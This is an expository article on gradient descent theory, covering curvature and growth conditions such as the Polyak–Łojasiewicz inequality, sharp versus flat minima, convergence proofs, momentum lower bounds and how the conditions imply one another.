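# Curvature and Growth Conditions for Gradient Descent, and Their Relation to Flat Minima

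## What are curvature conditions, and what do "sharp" and "flat" mean?

Gradient descent minimises a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. In machine learning the function is the *loss*, which measures how badly a model fits its training examples. Its inputs are the model's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. In a neural network these are mostly the weights on connections between units. Practitioners usually train with noisy or rescaled variants of gradient descent, but these build on the plain version, which is the best understood in theory.

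Curvature and growth conditions are inequalities about the shape of the loss around its lowest points. Some give a lower bound on how steep the loss is wherever it exceeds its minimum value. Others give a lower bound on how far the loss rises above that value at a given distance from a *minimiser*, a parameter setting where the loss takes its minimum value. Neural network losses are generally nonconvex, with a shape more irregular than a single bowl. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, points out that theorists classically considered it intractable to find global minima of such functions, but practitioners train networks reliably. If a suitable inequality held along the path of training, it would explain this reliability.

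A second line of research on the same landscape centers on the idea that models at *flat* minima, around which the loss rises slowly, do better on new data. The two literatures use the word "sharp" to mean different things.

### A quadratic with two curvatures

The *gradient* ∇f is the vector of a function's partial derivatives, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent moves the parameters w against it:

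w_next = w − η∇f(w),

where η is the *step size*, or learning rate. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and the eigenvalue that goes with each is the curvature of the function in that direction.

The function f(x, y) = ½(x² + 10y²) is a valley that is shallow along x and steep along y. Its gradient is (x, 10y), and its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 10. One step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 10η, and neither coordinate affects the other. The minimum is at the origin, so these factors determine how fast the error in each coordinate shrinks or grows.

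| Step size η | Factor on x | Factor on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | y is right after one step, x is slow |
| 2/11 ≈ 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.82 | both shrink equally fast |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −1 | y bounces across the valley for ever |
| 0.21 | 0.79 | −1.1 | y diverges |

The largest curvature limits the step size. With a step above 2/10, the steep coordinate overshoots by more each time. In general, the limit is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with curvatures 20 and 1, where the limit is 0.1. With a step of 0.09, gradient descent converges in both directions. With a step of 0.11, it still converges along the shallow direction but diverges along the steep one, so it diverges overall.

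With the step capped in this way, the smallest curvature limits how fast gradient descent converges. Shrinking the x-coordinate tenfold takes 22 steps at η = 0.1, and 12 even at the best step size, 2/11. *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) derives that, for curvatures from λ_min to λ_max, the best fixed step size is 2/(λ_max + λ_min), and the error is then multiplied by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) at each step, where κ = λ_max/λ_min is the *condition number*. In the example κ is 10. With a condition number of 1,000, a tenfold reduction takes about 1,150 steps.

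Both numbers have counterparts for functions that are not quadratic. A function is *smooth* with constant L if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, which caps the curvature at L. It is *convex* if its graph never dips below any of its tangents, and *strongly convex* with constant μ > 0 if it clears every tangent by at least a quadratic:

f(v) ≥ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), v − w⟩ + (μ/2)‖v − w‖².

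The example has L = 10 and μ = 1. Convexity without the quadratic term does not guarantee fast convergence. The function x⁴ is convex, but its curvature falls to zero at the minimum, so gradient descent becomes very slow near it. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) cites Yurii Nesterov's result that convergence to the minimiser of a smooth convex function can be arbitrarily slow. Strong convexity and smoothness together rule this out, because with a suitable step size the error falls by at least a fixed fraction at each step. Optimisation researchers call this *linear convergence*, although the decay is exponential.

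### Where strong convexity fails

A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimiser, because the loss must rise in every direction away from it. Large neural networks break this requirement because they have more parameters than training examples. Fitting n training examples exactly, which is called *interpolation*, means solving n equations in m unknown parameters. When m exceeds n, the model is *overparameterised*, and the solutions, if any exist, usually come in continuous families.

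The smallest case has one example and two parameters. Suppose the model's output is u + v and the target is 1, so the loss is ½(u + v − 1)². Every point on the line u + v = 1 is a minimiser. The curvature is 2 across the line and 0 along it, so strong convexity fails. The gradient has no component along the line, so the zero curvature does not slow gradient descent, which reaches a minimiser in one step with step size ½.

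Now let the output be the product uv, which a network of two weights in series computes on the input 1. The solutions form the hyperbola uv = 1, and the loss is no longer even convex. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) has a loss of about 0.16, and a convex function cannot be higher at a midpoint than at both ends. The same failure occurs arbitrarily close to any solution, because the hyperbola bends everywhere. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, prove more generally that if the outputs are sufficiently nonlinear in the parameters, the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of an interpolating solution, however small.

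The solution sets of real networks are very large. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, considers networks with m parameters, n training examples and smooth activation functions (the nonlinearity that each unit applies). The paper shows that, after at most an arbitrarily small change to the training labels, the minimisers that interpolate form a smooth surface of m − n dimensions. Each example contributes one equation, which removes one dimension. At a typical solution, the Hessian then has n positive eigenvalues and m − n zero eigenvalues. A single-output network with a million parameters and 50,000 examples would have 950,000 directions of zero curvature.

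Such a set need not be in one piece, and the hyperbola, for example, has two branches. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) gives an example closer to practice, with two ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), four weights, and two training inputs, 1 and −1, that both have target 1. One unit has to respond to the positive input and the other to the negative one. For the units to exchange roles, a unit's input weight would have to pass through zero, and at that point the network would fail to fit one of the examples. The solutions therefore form two separate pieces.

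Adding a third unit connects them. While its output weight is zero, its input weight can change without affecting the loss. The third unit can therefore move to the positive side and gradually replace the first unit there, so the first unit can cross over. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows more generally that when a network has only as many neurons as it needs, and its solutions are isolated points that differ only in the order of the neurons, adding one neuron to each layer connects all the solutions.

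Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proves connectedness for deep networks under stricter assumptions. The first hidden layer must have at least one more neuron than there are training examples, later layers must get narrower, and the conditions on the activation function exclude the ordinary ReLU. With one neuron fewer, a two-layer network can have a disconnected set of minimisers. The theorem does not cover ordinary practice, since few practical networks have a layer of 50,001 neurons for 50,000 images. Experimental evidence covers a wider range of networks. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review work that finds paths of near-zero loss between separately trained networks. Strong convexity fails if there is even one continuous family of solutions, so the case against it does not depend on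 these connectedness results.

A useful replacement would ignore directions along the solution set and require steepness only across it. The best-known candidate is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality,

‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(w) − f*),

where f* is the minimum value and μ > 0. It says that the gradient can be small only where the loss is already close to its minimum. As *Tackling benign nonconvexity with smoothing and stochastic gradients* (2022) notes, functions that satisfy it can have many global minima, and it still yields linear convergence on smooth functions. Related conditions use distance instead. *Quadratic growth*, for instance, requires f(w) − f* ≥ (μ/2)·dist(w, S)², where S is the set of minimisers.

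The sum model satisfies the PL inequality everywhere with μ = 2. For the product model, the squared gradient is exactly 2(u² + v²) times the loss, so the inequality holds in any region bounded away from u = v = 0, where the gradient is zero but the loss is ½. In neural networks, too, such conditions tend to hold in regions and not globally.

In larger models, a matrix replaces u² + v². The *Jacobian* J has one row per training example and one column per parameter, and each entry is the derivative of that example's output with respect to that parameter. The *tangent kernel* is the n × n matrix JJᵀ, divided by n if the loss is an average over examples. In the product model, J is the row (v, u), and JJᵀ is the single number u² + v². For the squared loss, Liu and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel at a given parameter vector serves as μ in the PL inequality there.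 This eigenvalue is always zero in an underparameterised model, so the result can establish the inequality only for models with at least as many parameters as examples.

### Two meanings of "sharp"

In optimisation, a function is sharp if it rises at least in proportion to the distance from its minimisers:

f(w) − f* ≥ μ·dist(w, S).

*Subgradient methods for sharp weakly convex functions* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2018) uses "sharp" this way. In deep learning, sharpness usually means large curvature. Cohen and colleagues define it strictly as the largest eigenvalue of the training loss Hessian, and say they do not claim that it is connected to generalisation.

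The functions |x| and 50x² show how much the two ideas differ. The graph of |x| is a V whose sides have slopes of −1 and 1, and the graph of 50x² is a narrow bowl. At x = 1 the bowl is much higher, at 50 compared with 1 for the V. The curves cross at x = 0.02, and closer to zero the V is higher, because it stays equally steep all the way to the minimum while the bowl's slope shrinks to zero. At x = 0.001 the V is 20 times as high as the bowl.

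The V is therefore sharp in the optimiser's sense. But its second derivative is zero on both sides and does not exist at the tip, so a Hessian-based measure does not detect this sharpness. The bowl has second derivative 100 everywhere, so it is the sharper of the two by the deep-learning measure, but it fails the optimiser's definition for every positive μ because the ratio of 50x² to |x| goes to zero at the minimum. Any smooth loss fails in the same way, since smoothness limits its rise near a minimiser to a multiple of the squared distance.

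The inequality from optimisation must also hold in every direction away from the solution set, whereas one steep direction is enough to make the top eigenvalue large. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) found in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* that the loss around their sharp minima rose steeply only within a small subspace, for example 5% of the dimensions. They briefly mention the definition of "sharp" from optimisation but set it aside as not useful for their purposes.

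Usage also varies within each field. *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (2023) extends the optimisation term to quadratic growth, which would make bowl-shaped minima sharp too. In deep learning, *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) mostly measures sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its eigenvalues. At a minimum in d dimensions, the largest eigenvalue lies between trace/d and the trace. For the quadratic with curvatures 1 and 10, that range is 5.5 to 11, but with millions of parameters the two measures can differ enormously. It is safest to use *sharp growth* for the V-shaped property and *sharpness* for the largest Hessian eigenvalue, unless a study specifies another measure.

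A *flat minimum* is one around which the loss rises slowly, as judged by a stated measure such as sharpness or trace. A direction of zero curvature is not enough to make a minimum flat in this sense. Every solution of the product model has one such direction, along the hyperbola, but the curvature across the hyperbola is u² + v², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1).

Flatness is of interest because it might predict the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. Training loss cannot predict this gap among interpolating solutions, because it is zero for all of them. The flat minima hypothesis is that sharper solutions have larger gaps. The evidence is mixed, even within single studies. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) found the predicted correlation among networks trained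 by the same method at a fixed learning rate, but not when the learning rate decayed during training.

This is in tension with the optimisation theory, because steep growth away from the solutions helps gradient descent, while slow growth supposedly helps the trained model. In the product model, u² + v² at a solution is both the μ of the PL inequality and the sharpness, so a larger value means both faster progress at a fixed small step and a sharper minimum. All these solutions compute the same function, so the sharper ones cannot predict worse, which is already a difficulty for the simplest form of the hypothesis. With more than one training example, μ and the sharpness can differ, because convergence depends on the smallest nonzero curvature and sharpness is the largest curvature.

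## Why does gradient descent converge fast under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality?

A gradient step on a smooth function lowers the loss by at least an amount proportional to the squared gradient norm. The PL inequality guarantees that the squared gradient norm is at least proportional to the excess loss, f(w) − f*. Each step therefore removes at least a fixed fraction of the excess. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) proves this in a few lines without assuming convexity.

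### The proof

If f is smooth with constant L, it lies below a quadratic that touches it at the current point w:

f(v) ≤ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), v − w⟩ + (L/2)‖v − w‖².

Gradient descent with step size 1/L moves to v = w − ∇f(w)/L. The middle term on the right is then −‖∇f(w)‖²/L and the last term is ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2L), so

f(w_next) ≤ f(w) − ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2L).

This holds for every smooth function. Replacing ‖∇f(w)‖² by its lower bound from the PL inequality, 2μ(f(w) − f*), and subtracting f* from both sides gives

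f(w_next) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)(f(w) − f*).

With step size η = 1/L, the excess loss after k steps is at most (1 − μ/L)^k times its initial value. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to L/μ, which plays the role of the condition number. For any η between 0 and 2/L, each step multiplies the bound by 1 − μη(2 − Lη), which is smallest at η = 1/L.

The bound is somewhat loose. For the quadratic ½(x² + 10y²), with L = 10 and μ = 1, it guarantees that the loss falls by at least 10% per step, but the slow coordinate's share of the loss falls by 19%. *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization* (Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani, 2022) improves the factor at step size 1/L to (2L − 2μ)/(2L + μ), which guarantees a 14% decrease here. When μ is much smaller than L, this lowers the bound on the number of steps needed by about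 a third.

They also prove a converse. Suppose that from every point whose loss is no higher than at the start, one step of size 1/L shrinks the excess loss to at most γ times its value, with γ < 1. By smoothness, the step cannot lower the loss by more than 3‖∇f(w)‖²/(2L). The squared gradient must then be at least (2L/3)(1 − γ)(f(w) − f*), which is a PL inequality. So no weaker condition on that set can guarantee that each step shrinks the excess loss by at least a constant factor.

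### A nonconvex example

The standard one-dimensional example, from Karimi and colleagues, is f(x) = x² + 3sin²x. Its minimum is 0, at x = 0. The derivative is 2x + 3sin 2x and the second derivative is 2 + 6cos 2x, which ranges from −4 to 8, so L = 8 and the function is not convex. A solution sheet from the University of Mannheim shows the non-convexity directly, since f(π/2) ≈ 5.47 is greater than the average of f(0) and f(π), which is about 4.93.

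The function has a shoulder near x = 2.2, where the slope drops to about 1.5 although the loss is still 6.8. The slope never reaches zero there, so gradient descent slows down but does not get stuck.

The best global PL constant is the minimum of f′(x)²/(2f(x)) over all x ≠ 0, which is about 0.1755, at x ≈ ±2.20. Karimi and colleagues published the constant 1/32, or about 0.031, which is valid but less than a fifth of the best constant. The Mannheim sheet gives 1/6, a much closer value estimated from a plot. Near x = 0, where f has its minimum, f(x) is approximately 4x², so the ratio approaches 8, which equals L.

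These differences greatly affect the guarantee. Starting from x = 3 with step 1/8, gradient descent produces the iterates 2.35, 2.14, 1.95, 1.72, 1.39, 0.92, 0.33 and 0.017. The table compares this run with the bound from the factor 1 − μ/L.

| Basis | μ | Steps to cut the loss a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Published constant | 1/32 | 1,765 |
| Best global constant | 0.1755 | 312 |
| Actual run from x = 3 | – | 8 |

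Even the best global constant leaves most of the gap between the bound and the actual run. A global μ is set by the worst point, and the bound applies the rate at that point to every step. The run crosses the shoulder in a few steps and then speeds up, and close to zero each step roughly cubes the error. The proof needs the inequality only at the points that gradient descent visits, so a constant measured along the path can give a much better bound than a global one.

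Even so, the PL inequality holds over a much wider region here than local strong convexity, the traditional assumption for this kind of analysis. The curvature turns negative at |x| ≈ 0.96, so an analysis based on strong convexity would begin only once gradient descent got closer to zero than that.

### How far gradient descent travels

The PL inequality also limits the length of the path. The calculation is cleanest for *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, in which the parameters move with velocity −∇f(x). Along the flow, the excess loss δ = f(x) − f* falls at the rate ‖∇f(x)‖², so its square root falls at the rate

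‖∇f(x)‖²/(2√δ).

The PL inequality says that ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ √(2μδ). Applying it to one of the two factors of ‖∇f(x)‖ shows that √δ falls at a rate of at least √(μ/2)·‖∇f(x)‖. But ‖∇f(x)‖ is the speed of the flow, so every unit of distance travelled uses up at least √(μ/2) of √δ. The supply is √(f(x₀) − f*), and therefore

path length ≤ √(2(f(x₀) − f*)/μ).

A similar calculation for gradient descent with step 1/L gives at most twice this length.

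If f is L-smooth, f(x₀) − f* is at most L/2 times the squared distance from x₀ to the nearest minimiser, so the flow travels at most √(L/μ) times that distance. *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow* (Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas, 2019) proves a bound of this order for both gradient descent and gradient flow. It also shows that in d dimensions, with κ = L/μ, the worst-case ratio of path length to distance for PL functions is at least of order min(√d, κ^(1/4)), up to logarithmic factors. For quadratics, the worst-case ratio grows only like min(√d, √(log κ)).

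The PL inequality only needs to hold in a ball around x₀ with a radius larger than √(2(f(x₀) − f*)/μ). To leave the ball, the flow would have to travel at least the full radius, but the path bound applies inside the ball and limits the path to a shorter length. The flow therefore stays inside, and the excess loss decays at least as fast as e^(−2μt).

If the loss is nonnegative and ‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μf(x) throughout a large enough ball around the starting point, the gradient flow has finite length and its loss goes to zero, so it converges to a zero-loss solution inside the ball. The argument doesn't need to assume beforehand that the ball contains a minimiser. Because the inequality only has to hold inside the ball, the argument is suitable for neural networks, whose losses usually have stationary points that are not global minima and so cannot satisfy the PL inequality everywhere.

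Underestimating the constant also loosens the bound on path length. In the one-dimensional example, the path from x = 3 has length 3, but the bound is 10.2 with the best global constant and 24.1 with the smaller, published one. A proof that used the published constant would therefore have to establish the inequality over a much larger region.

### Noisy gradients

Training usually uses *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch at each step. With a constant step size, noise in these estimates generally stops the loss from converging to its minimum.

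Suppose the estimates are correct on average and their variance is at most σ². For a step size α ≤ 1/L, the argument above gains one extra term:

expected next excess ≤ (1 − μα)·(current excess) + Lα²σ²/2.

The first term shrinks the excess, and the second adds a fixed amount at every step. They balance when the excess is αLσ²/(2μ), the noise floor. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) prove this version in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a retrospective on their 2016 article, to repair the original theorem, which assumed a bound on the size of the stochastic gradients themselves. That bound cannot hold globally under the PL inequality, because the gradient must grow without limit as the loss does.

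With a constant step size, SGD can stall above the minimum loss. One example is fitting a single number w to two targets, 1 and −1, with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². The best w is 0, but each example's gradient there still has size 1, so SGD keeps moving away from it. With α = 0.1, the average excess loss settles at about 0.026, below the theorem's limit of 0.05. Halving the step size halves that limit, which supports the common practice of cutting the step size when progress stalls. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/k, the excess loss goes to zero, but only at a rate of 1/k.

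If both targets were 1, both gradients would vanish at w = 1 and SGD would settle there. Interpolation has this effect in general. When every example's loss is nonnegative and smooth with constant L_max, its squared gradient is at most 2L_max times its value. Averaging over examples and applying the PL inequality with f* = 0 bounds the mean squared stochastic gradient by (L_max/μ)‖∇f(w)‖², so the noise fades along with the gradient. With step size μ/(L·L_max), each step multiplies the expected loss by at most 1 − μ²/(L·L_max), so it converges to zero. This argument guarantees only a slow rate when μ is small, but stronger assumptions on the noise improve it. According to the retrospective, Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt (2019) showed that SGD keeps its linear convergence under interpolation when the PL inequality replaces strong convexity.

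### Why momentum does not improve the worst case

Momentum methods add part of the previous movement to each new step. On strongly convex functions, Nesterov's version reduces the number of steps from the order of L/μ to the order of √(L/μ). When the condition number L/μ is 1,000, this is a reduction from about 1,000 steps to about 32, ignoring constants and the accuracy term. The PL inequality can replace strong convexity in many convergence proofs, which suggested that momentum might give the same speedup under PL.

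No first-order method, meaning one that learns about the function only through its gradients, can improve on gradient descent's worst-case rate under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality by more than a constant factor. *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions* (Yue, Fang and Lin, 2022) constructs functions on which every such method needs on the order of (L/μ)·log(1/ε) gradients to cut the excess loss to a fraction ε of its initial value. Gradient descent achieves this bound up to a constant factor.

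Their function links many coordinates in a chain. At the start, only the first coordinate has a nonzero gradient, and each later coordinate's gradient stays zero until the coordinate before it has moved. A method can therefore move at most one new coordinate per gradient evaluation, however it combines earlier gradients.

Nesterov's hard examples for convex optimisation are also chains, but a purely quadratic chain of T coordinates has a condition number of order T², so crossing it in about T steps is consistent with the accelerated rate. Yue and colleagues add a nonconvex term to each coordinate, whose slope drops to zero in a narrow window around the starting value. The coordinate stays there until a change in its neighbour moves it. At the start the gradient has length 1 and the loss is at most 3T, so the ratio in the PL inequality is of order 1/T. They prove that it stays at least of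 that order everywhere. L/μ is therefore proportional to T rather than T², and the T steps needed to cross the chain are on the order of L/μ. Adding further blocks of T coordinates, each with starting values 7/8 as large as those in the block before, gives the factor log(1/ε).

*Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds under α-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2026), where "sharp" means "tight", extends the result to the weaker inequalities f(x) − f* ≤ τ‖∇f(x)‖^α with 1 ≤ α < 2. Gradient descent then needs on the order of ε^(−(2−α)/α) steps to reduce the excess loss to ε, and no deterministic first-order method can improve on that rate without a further assumption such as convexity.

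These are worst cases, and the difficulty is in getting close to a minimiser. Close enough to its minimiser, Yue and colleagues' function (before they rescale it) is a quadratic with curvatures between 1 and 5, which is easy for any of these methods. *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C² functions* (Feng and Yuan, 2026) proves that momentum does help near minimisers if the function is twice continuously differentiable and satisfies the PL inequality there. With the best settings and a local condition number of 1,000, the paper's rate implies about 62 steps for a tenfold reduction in distance, compared with about 1,150 for gradient descent. The result doesn't cover how long it takes to get close.

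Hermant (2026), in *Acceleration for Polyak–Łojasiewicz Functions with a Gradient Aiming Condition*, asks what further property would make momentum useful along the whole path. Momentum accumulates past directions, so it should help when they consistently point towards the solution. For a function with a single minimiser x*, the aiming condition is

⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ a‖∇f(x)‖‖x − x*‖, with 0 < a ≤ 1.

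The number a is a lower limit on the cosine of the angle between the downhill direction and the direction to the minimiser. Hermant's guaranteed rate for a randomised form of Nesterov's method, which holds with high probability, beats the usual μ/L rate of gradient descent when

a ≥ (L₀/μ₀)^(1/4)·√(μ/L).

μ₀ and L₀ are the constants of the tightest quadratics that bound the excess loss from below and above. If L/μ is 10,000 and L₀/μ₀ is 16, the threshold is only 0.02, so the downhill direction may be almost 89 degrees off target. With a = 0.5, the guaranteed rate would be 25 times that of gradient descent. The condition may fail at some points, as long as it holds on a suitable average along the path. Hermant also gives a two-dimensional PL function that violates the condition, on which gradient descent outperforms momentum early in training.

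The criterion is best read as a sufficient condition for acceleration, because it can miss cases where momentum works. For a strongly convex quadratic, a can be as low as 2√(μL)/(μ + L), which is about 0.06 at a condition number of 1,000. The threshold at that condition number is about 0.18, so the test can fail for strongly convex quadratics, where acceleration is best established. Hermant explains that a and μ are each determined by a worst-case point, and that these points differ for quadratics. A definition that balances the two removes the problem but is harder to interpret.

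### From 1963 to the 2026 retrospective

In 1963, Boris Polyak showed that gradient descent converges linearly under this inequality. The same year, Stanisław Łojasiewicz showed that every real-analytic function satisfies an inequality of this type near each critical point, though possibly with a different exponent. Karimi and colleagues report that Leżański also discussed such a condition that year, for gradient methods in infinite-dimensional spaces.

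By 2015, optimisation researchers had proposed many substitutes for strong convexity, often with long proofs. Karimi and colleagues wanted the simplest proof that gradient descent converges linearly for least squares, where the loss ½‖Ax − b‖² may have many minimisers. The PL inequality follows almost immediately in that case, with μ equal to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of AᵀA. They first called the condition "strong invexity", found that the name already had another meaning, and then discovered the 1963 papers. In their 2016 article, they gave the condition its present name, compared it with the alternatives, and used it to simplify proofs for several other algorithms.

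The AISTATS conference rejected the paper, partly because of a technical error. One reviewer wrote that "whether it is really useful in practice is unclear to me". ECML accepted a corrected version, which has since been cited several thousand times and won a Test of Time Award in 2026.

According to the retrospective, Francis Bach objected in 2015 that μ may be so small that the linear rate is useless for any realistic number of steps. With L/μ equal to a million, 10,000 steps are guaranteed to reduce f − f* by only about 1%. For convex functions, the standard guarantee, L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2k) after k steps, still applies because it does not depend on μ. It gives the better bound early on, and the linear rate gives the better bound later. Nonconvex functions generally have no such fallback, so the objection still applies to them unless μ is reasonably large along the path that gradient descent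 takes.

Another objection is that the condition is hard to verify, partly because the sum of two PL functions need not be PL. The functions x² + 3sin²x and (x − 12)²/10 both satisfy the inequality. At x ≈ 2.44 their slopes are about 1.9 and −1.9 and cancel, so the sum has a stationary point with value 16.3, above its minimum of about 14.0 near x = 0.31. Strong convexity, by contrast, is preserved when any convex function is added. The difference matters in machine learning because a training loss is a sum over examples.

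Karimi and colleagues acknowledge this and instead prove the inequality for the whole sum at once, using its structure. The standard example is least squares, where the loss is a strongly convex function of the outputs Ax, and the matrix A determines how much of that steepness carries over to the parameters. For neural networks, the tangent kernel plays a similar role.

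## How are the conditions related, and what do they imply about the set of minima?

The PL inequality gives the shortest convergence proof, but another condition may be easier to check for a particular loss. Researchers have therefore worked out which conditions imply which others, and how much the constant shrinks in each implication. If the function is smooth enough, the conditions also restrict the shape of its set of minimisers.

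### Six conditions

The PL inequality relates the length of the gradient to the excess loss, and quadratic growth relates the excess loss to the distance from the set S of minimisers. The *error bound* relates the gradient directly to the distance:

‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ μ·dist(x, S).

The *restricted secant inequality* also constrains the direction of the gradient. If p(x) is the minimiser nearest to x, it requires

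⟨∇f(x), x − p(x)⟩ ≥ μ·dist(x, S)².

The downhill direction must then be less than 90 degrees from the direction to p(x), so any small enough gradient step brings x closer to that minimiser.

*Quasar-convexity* is a weakened form of convexity. The tangent to a convex function at x cannot be above f* at the minimiser, which means that ⟨∇f(x), x − p(x)⟩ ≥ f(x) − f*. Quasar-convexity multiplies the right-hand side by a factor κ between 0 and 1, and the strong version adds a quadratic term:

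⟨∇f(x), x − p(x)⟩ ≥ κ(f(x) − f*) + (κγ/2)·dist(x, S)².

*Quasar-Convex Optimization* (Ahookhosh, de Brito and colleagues, 2026) uses one fixed minimiser in place of p(x), so the strong version forces the minimiser to be unique. With the nearest minimiser, as in the retrospective by Karimi and colleagues, there can be many minimisers. *Continuized Acceleration for Quasar Convex Functions in Non-Convex Optimization* (2023) shows that a quasar-convex function with quadratic growth is strongly quasar-convex, because quadratic growth makes part of the term κ(f(x) − f*) at least as large as the quadratic term. Hermant shows that this class does not guarantee the speedup from momentum that PL functions lack, although some researchers had hoped it would.

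The sixth condition is strong convexity, which implies all the others.

### The implications and their constants

In the table, μ is the constant of the condition on the left. "Globally" means the conclusion holds everywhere if the assumption does. "Locally" means the conclusion holds in some neighbourhood of a minimiser, possibly a smaller one than where the assumption holds. A function is *C²* if its Hessian exists and is continuous.

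| Condition | Implies | With constant | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | Restricted secant, PL | μ | Globally |
| Strong quasar-convexity (κ, γ) | Restricted secant | κγ/(2 − κ) | Globally |
| Strong quasar-convexity (κ, γ) | PL | κ²γ | Globally |
| Restricted secant | Strong quasar-convexity, for any κ ≤ 1 below 2μ/L | γ = 2μ/κ − L | Globally, if L-smooth |
| Restricted secant | Error bound | μ | Globally |
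| Error bound | PL | μ²/L | Globally, if L-smooth |
| Error bound | PL | Any μ′ < μ | Locally, if C² |
| Error bound | Quadratic growth | μ | Globally |
| PL | Error bound, quadratic growth | μ | Globally |
| PL | Restricted secant | Any μ′ < μ | Locally, if C² |
| Quadratic growth | Restricted secant | μ/2 | Globally, if convex |
| Quadratic growth | Restricted secant, error bound, PL | Any μ′ < μ | Locally, if C² |

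For L-smooth functions, the global conditions form a chain from strongest to weakest. Strong convexity implies strong quasar-convexity and the restricted secant inequality, which are equivalent. Either of these implies the error bound and PL, which are also equivalent, and either of those implies quadratic growth.

Most of the proofs are short. The restricted secant inequality implies the error bound because an inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, here ‖∇f(x)‖·dist(x, S). The error bound implies PL because smoothness gives f(x) − f* ≤ (L/2)·dist(x, S)², and the error bound gives dist(x, S) ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖/μ. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives a PL constant of μ²/L. Ahookhosh and colleagues print this constant as μ/L, without the square, but for f(x) = 50x², where μ and L are both 100, that would give 1 instead of the correct 100.

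The path-length bound shows that PL implies quadratic growth. Gradient flow from x ends at a minimiser, so its path is at least dist(x, S) long, and the bound limits its length to √(2(f(x) − f*)/μ). Therefore dist(x, S) is at most √(2(f(x) − f*)/μ), and squaring both sides gives quadratic growth with the same μ.

Quadratic growth does not imply PL in general. *Error Bounds, PL Condition, and Quadratic Growth for Weakly Convex Functions* (Liao, Ding and Zheng, 2023) gives the example x² + 6sin²x, the earlier PL example with 6 in place of 3. It is never below x², so it grows quadratically. But it has a local minimum at x ≈ 2.61 with a value of about 8.4, where gradient descent can get stuck. Of the six conditions, only quadratic growth allows a local minimum that is not global.

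Every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum, so for convex functions quadratic growth implies PL. Liao and colleagues show that this implication still holds with a limited amount of negative curvature. If adding (ρ/2)‖x‖² to a function makes it convex, and the original function's quadratic growth constant exceeds ρ, then the restricted secant inequality, the error bound and PL all follow. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the function x² + 3sin²x satisfies PL, although its growth constant is 2 and ρ is 4.

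PL also does not imply the restricted secant inequality, except in one dimension. In the plane, the downhill direction can point away from the only minimiser while gradient descent still converges linearly. Karimi and colleagues call their example of this a "toilet flush" function. In polar coordinates, one function that behaves this way is

f = r²(1 + ½ sin(θ + 8 ln r)),

which has a valley that spirals into the origin. Where θ + 8 ln r = π, the downhill direction is within about 14 degrees of pointing straight away from the origin. Yet the function satisfies PL everywhere, with a constant of about 0.016. Hermant's aiming condition excludes this behaviour. Under that condition with constant a, a PL function with constant μ satisfies the restricted secant inequality with constant aμ.

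Karimi and colleagues used Google's Gemini to help find counterexamples showing that no further equivalences hold among these conditions for smooth functions in general. They left open whether quadratic growth implies PL on a bounded region around the solutions when all stationary points of a smooth function are global minimisers. Gemini produced incorrect proofs in both directions.

### Near a minimiser, the conditions coincide

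The spiral function has a Lipschitz gradient, but it is not C², because its curvature at the origin depends on the direction and distance of approach. For C² functions the differences between most of the conditions disappear near a minimiser. Rebjock and Boumal (2024), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, prove that PL, the error bound and quadratic growth are then locally equivalent, with almost no loss in the constant. They are also equivalent to a geometric condition, the *Morse–Bott property*. It has two parts:

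- Near the point in question, the minimisers form a smooth surface (of any dimension, including a curve or a single point).
- The Hessian is zero only along the surface, and its curvature is positive in every direction perpendicular to it.

If the curvatures perpendicular to the surface of minima are all at least μ, the other conditions hold near the surface with any constant below μ. At a small distance t from the surface, the excess loss is at least about μt²/2 (quadratic growth), the gradient has length at least about μt (the error bound), and the gradient's component pointing away from the surface is also at least about μt (the restricted secant inequality).

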